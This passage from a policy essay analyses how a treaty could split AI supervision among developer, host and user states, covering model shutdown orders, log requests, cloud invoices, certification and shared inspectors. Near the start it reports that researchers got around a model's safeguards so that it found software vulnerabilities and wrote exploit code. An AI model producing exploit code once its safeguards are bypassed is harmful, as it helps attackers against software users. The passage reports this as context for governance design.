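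No deploying state could have done anything similar. Mottley's proposed kill switch, for example, would shut off a model only in Barbados. The legal order also seems to have worked better than persuasion. Bove cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so a foreign government that can only make requests would presumably achieve less.

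The case is weaker evidence that a home state can monitor misuse. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The evidence therefore came from another company's tests, and the government could shut the model off without knowing who was misusing it.

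It is also unclear whether the shutdown made anyone safer. The administration feared that hostile actors would bypass the safeguards. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the directive did not cover. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

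Foreign governments have reason to worry about relying on this kind of supervision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. In August the US government reportedly completed a framework for frontier models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious misuse, and its threat reports before publication. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but most governments have no such access.

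A treaty that relied on home states could require them to publish their rules, and to give partners reasons and some notice before withdrawing a model. The United States might refuse these terms, particularly the notice requirement. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers keep enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid "dependence becoming subordination". A hospital could do this on a small scale by keeping a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one, but the backup would be outside the safeguards the home state was supposed to enforce.

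### Requests for users' conversations

Giving foreign police a way to request logs also exposes innocent users. A government could accuse a journalist of fraud to obtain their conversations. Extradition treaties commonly deal with a similar danger by covering only acts that are crimes in both countries. An AI treaty could use the same rule and also require a court order.

This protection takes some authority away from the deploying state. If the deploying state bans political deepfakes but the home state's law protects them, the deploying state's police will get no records about them. The home state's courts would in effect decide which laws the deploying state could enforce with a provider's help.

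Court orders also take time, and the records may be deleted before one is issued. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so if a bank discovers a fraud after 45 days, the conversations may be gone. Longer storage would help the police but would put more private data at risk of theft. A reasonable compromise would let police ask the provider to preserve one account's records immediately, but require a court's approval before the provider releases them. This would help with crimes noticed within the 30 days.

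### Records from cloud companies

Cloud companies could provide a second set of records. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states license data center operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to rent computing to unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes.

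Invoices are useful evidence because the cloud company needs them to get paid. Suppose a developer declares that it rented 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 1.2 million chip-days, but the cloud company's invoices add up to 1.5 million. The undeclared 300,000 chip-days would be enough for about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the training run used as an example earlier. Inspectors could find this discrepancy without seeing the model or the training data.

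A developer might also divide a run of 10^26 operations among ten cloud companies, each of which would see a customer with about 2,900 chips for 100 days. None of the companies would report the developer if they only had to report customers who reached the cap. If they instead had to report anyone who used 1,000 chips for a month, all ten would file reports, and a treaty body could add them up. The developer's remaining option would be to rent through ten shell companies, so the cloud companies would also have to find out who owned their customers.

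Billing records are much less useful for detecting misuse. A company that rents out chips knows who pays and for how long, but often doesn't know what customers use their models for. To report high-risk uses, it would have to search customers' private data or accept their own descriptions of what they are doing. Misuse can also require only a single chip, far below the licensing threshold. Cloud companies may have better records when they sell access to a finished model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Fable 5. The treaty would then have to specify whether the developer or the cloud company keeps the logs, because otherwise each might rely on the other to do it.

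Failures would show up as invoices that didn't match declarations, customers that didn't exist, or a site that used too much power for the chips it had supposedly rented out. Inspectors can check a developer's account against a cloud company's records, but the same government often supervises both companies because most large cloud companies are American or Chinese.

### Certifying national systems

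A treaty body could judge whether a state has a working system for supervising AI, rather than whether it prevented each misuse. Trager and colleagues call this jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would set minimum standards, check that a state had put them into law and could enforce them, and certify the state as a whole. National regulators would still inspect the companies.

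Certified states would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips or models. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be automatic unless a state acted to stop it. They cite a study which found that international treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

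Their main model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

Like peer review, certification would let auditors check deployment duties without reading users' conversations. It also keeps most of a developer's secrets within the developer's home state. A drafter could go further than Trager and colleagues by setting different requirements for each role. For example, a deploying state might be certified for supervising its banks and hospitals even if it had nobody who could evaluate a frontier model.

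The method would be hardest to apply to the states that matter most. If the auditors refused to certify the United States, other members would have to stop buying products that relied on American AI, and few would be willing to. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version could collapse if a few large markets left. A small state would be much easier to exclude, but its users would then probably turn to open-weight models, as they might after a listing like FATF's.

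A certificate can also go out of date between audits. The treaty body could look for undeserved certificates by checking them against other evidence, such as test reports that a certified regulator ignored, or many attacks that foreign providers traced to a certified state. In aviation, a disaster can expose poor oversight. Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after an airliner that had taken off from the Egyptian resort crashed in the Sinai desert. The effects of AI misuse are usually less conspicuous, so a poor regulator might keep its certificate for longer.

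### Shared inspectors

Small states could also share inspectors. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the international organisation would inspect companies for any state that asked, and the state would impose the penalties. They argue that this would save small states the cost of building a technical agency, keeping it up to date and protecting the sensitive data it collected.

Sharing specialists could greatly reduce the number that states need to employ. Suppose 30 states each need a team of 12 specialists for two months a year. If each state employed its own team, they would need 360 people in total, most of whom would have little to do for the other ten months. A shared service that spread its visits over the year could do the same work with five teams, or 60 people.

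Outside inspectors may also be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of an elevator company. He said that if a sign showed the building's owner had inspected the elevator, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". Aviation again offers a precedent for sharing expertise. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train people there.

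However, inspectors who work for a state can use only that state's powers. If Kenya invited a shared team, the team could enter a Kenyan bank, but it would have no more right to an American provider's logs than Kenya has. The United States would also have to admit the team, but Trager and colleagues expect states with leading developers to do their own inspections, because foreign inspectors might learn how to build the models. Shared inspectors would therefore be most useful for checking duties on local firms and small data centers.

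They would also take some decisions away from local authorities. Richer members would probably supply most of the specialists, who might concentrate on the risks their own governments cared about. A host government could keep control of the penalties, but it might then fail to act on the inspectors' reports. The treaty body could detect this by counting how many serious findings the state had acted on within, say, six months. It could detect careless inspectors by sending a second team to a few of the same sites and comparing the results.

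### Starting duties when a state is ready

If a state can't yet perform a duty, the treaty can delay the duty and pay for the preparations. The ozone treaty did both, while the global health rules set a deadline that many states missed. A practical test would be a better trigger than a calendar date. For instance, a state's duty to collect incident reports could begin once its new office has correctly handled 18 of 20 test reports.

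Small reporting offices would not cost much. If an office with ten employees and their equipment cost $600,000 a year, offices in 100 countries would cost $60 million a year. By comparison, the Multilateral Fund has paid out an average of about $110 million a year since 1991. Specialists who could test frontier models would cost much more, and AI companies might hire them away.

A government that dislikes the duty could fail the test on purpose to remain exempt. The treaty could therefore start the duty by a fixed date, perhaps five years away, whatever the test result, unless donors had failed to pay. Even so, AI misuse in that country might go unreported until then, and criminals might take advantage.

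If the tests continued after the duty began, it would be fairly easy to see when an office was failing. An office that handled 18 out of 20 test reports in its first year and 7 in its third has probably lost its trained staff. But funding doesn't give an office power over a foreign provider, so the duty to obtain a provider's logs should not start automatically once the office is ready.

### What deploying states can do themselves

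If home states supervise the models, deploying states still have to decide where to focus their own efforts. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that states without frontier developers can't steer AI development in the United States or China. For example, a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration to pressure Europe. Leicht thinks these states should concentrate on how AI enters their own societies and on defenses against misuse. Criminals may target people in rich middle powers early, while their governments are still unprepared.

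The events of June fit Leicht's view of who controls the models. They also raise a problem for duties on home states. If Washington won't let other countries influence how it governs AI, it may also refuse to promise Kenya an answer within ten days. The promise would be easier to accept than a limit on development, since it would require American companies to share some records but wouldn't stop them from building anything. It would also bring the United States reports of misuse that its own agencies might have missed, though these benefits may not be enough to persuade it.

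Schwab and colleagues address Leicht's argument directly. They point out that most of the rules in their sample already apply to the use of AI, so these governments have largely made the change Leicht recommends. They think the governments could now close several gaps without waiting for a treaty:

- A state with an AI testing institute could give somebody the power to act on its results.
- A state that has banned a use of AI could name an authority to look for breaches. Dubai's financial free zone did something like this in 2026, when it added a certification scheme to prohibitions from 2023.
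- A state that can't penalise a foreign provider could send its incident records to the EU's AI Office, which can investigate the provider. The state would then depend on European priorities.

These steps are compatible with most of what Leicht wants, and the first two require no foreign help. They would help a state better supervise what it can already reach, but in a poor country that may not include the provider.

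Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different objection, that rules on use can burden many more people than rules on developers. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI in decisions that could affect access to jobs, loans or other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Companies would also have had to answer technical questions about systems they hadn't built.

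A treaty that put a similar duty on every business would overwhelm a small regulator. If a country has 40,000 businesses that use AI, and five inspectors who each make 40 visits a year, visiting every business once will take 200 years. If the duty covers only 30 banks and 50 large hospitals, the inspectors can visit them all in about five months. The narrower duty would leave most uses of AI unsupervised, but the state could at least show that it was meeting its obligations under the treaty.

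Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, for example those that spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They also criticise rules that apply only to models above a certain amount of training. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, was small but outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming in 2024. A duty on the whole company would cover its small models and its procedures, such as running its filters on every platform. Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about American law, and they accept that some rules on use may be justified. Their argument still supports placing the broad safeguards on a few providers and giving deploying states short lists of firms to supervise.

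Leicht has since suggested a more ambitious way out of dependence, which is for middle powers to jointly build their own frontier models. They would then have a provider's records and a home state's powers, along with the duties of an AI-developing state. Leicht made the suggestion in an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, recorded on 19 June while the two Anthropic models were offline, but thinks it probably won't happen. Leicht and Dean Ball also argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that these countries can compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Heavy duties on every user would make that harder.

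### An allocation for three states

Suppose State A has three frontier developers, which also sell access to their models. State B hosts large data centers where A's companies train and run models. State C has no large data centers, but its people use A's models over the internet and download open-weight models. All three states join a treaty with the five duties discussed earlier and a rule on publishing weights. The table shows one way to divide the work.

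| Duty | Who acts | Who holds the evidence | Who checks | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | A limits its developers' runs at home and in B. B declares its chips and admits inspectors. C declares its chip imports | Developers, data center operators, C's customs office and power company | Treaty inspectors | Hidden sites and runs spread over many small ones |
| Approval before training | A's regulator approves training plans. Operators in A and B refuse large runs without approval | Developers, operators and A's regulator | Treaty inspectors match approvals to large runs | Whether A judged the plans well, if it keeps them secret |
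| Access control | A's providers identify customers and protect the weights. Operators in B protect the buildings | Providers and operators | A's regulator, with treaty inspectors sampling customer files | Shared accounts and copies stolen without trace |
| Misuse prevention | A's providers run filters and close accounts. C supervises its banks and hospitals and investigates crimes | Providers have the prompts, and victims in C know the damage | A's regulator and treaty inspectors test the filters. C tests whether A answers requests | Users' intentions and misuse that nobody notices |
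| Incident reporting | Providers in A, operators in B and supervised firms in C report to their own regulators | The reporting companies and the victims | The treaty body compares the three states' lists | Incidents that are on none of the lists |
| Tests before publishing weights | A's developers test models before release. Companies that run them for customers in A and B keep accounts and logs | The developer before release, mostly the user afterwards | A's regulator before release, anyone afterwards | Private use of downloaded copies |

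State B has to show which chips it hosts, who rents them and which large training runs took place. It doesn't have to explain what users asked a model, because it has no access to the prompts. If A declares eight large runs in B and B's operators report nine, inspectors know which one to investigate. B still gives up some authority, because A decides which runs may go ahead on B's territory. The treaty could let B refuse a run that A had approved, but not let it approve one that A had rejected.

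State C has to show customs and electricity records, reports from its supervised firms, and what it did in response. It is not in breach when a provider's filter fails. But if C reports no AI-assisted fraud in a year when A's providers closed 40 accounts for defrauding C's banks, C has to explain why its banks did not notice the fraud.

State A has the most duties and the most evidence, and is the hardest to check. Treaty inspectors can test its providers' filters and sample their files, but A could cite national security to deny them further access. C's requests put some outside pressure on A, because C knows about damage that A can't conceal.

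Suppose criminals commit 100 AI-assisted frauds against bank customers in C in one year. They use A's providers for 60 and run open-weight models on their own computers for the other 40. C's banks notice half of each kind, so C sends A 50 requests. Thirty of these requests involve an account with A's providers, and the providers find and close 24 of those accounts. They reply to the other 26 requests that they have no record.

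A and C can then both show that they did what they promised. C sent 50 reports, and A gave 50 answers and made its providers close 24 accounts. But in 76 of the 100 cases nobody closed an account, because the banks missed 50 frauds, the providers missed six accounts, and 20 of the reported frauds involved no provider.

C can't tell which of the 26 empty answers involved open-weight models and which involved accounts the providers missed or concealed, but the test accounts would help it estimate the split. If the providers find 80% of C's test accounts, and real accounts are about as easy to find, the 24 they found suggest that about 30 of the reported frauds went through the providers. The other 20 probably involved open-weight models or some other provider. That estimate of 20 would be too high if the providers had learned to recognise the test accounts.

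If A's providers improve their safeguards, more criminals will probably switch to open-weight models, and C will get more empty answers even though A is doing its job better. A's developers could test new models more carefully before publishing the weights, but that wouldn't affect copies already on criminals' computers or models from countries outside the treaty. C's bank supervisor could still require banks to phone customers on a known number before making unusually large transfers. That would stop some frauds whichever model the criminal used, and C could check its banks' compliance without A's help.
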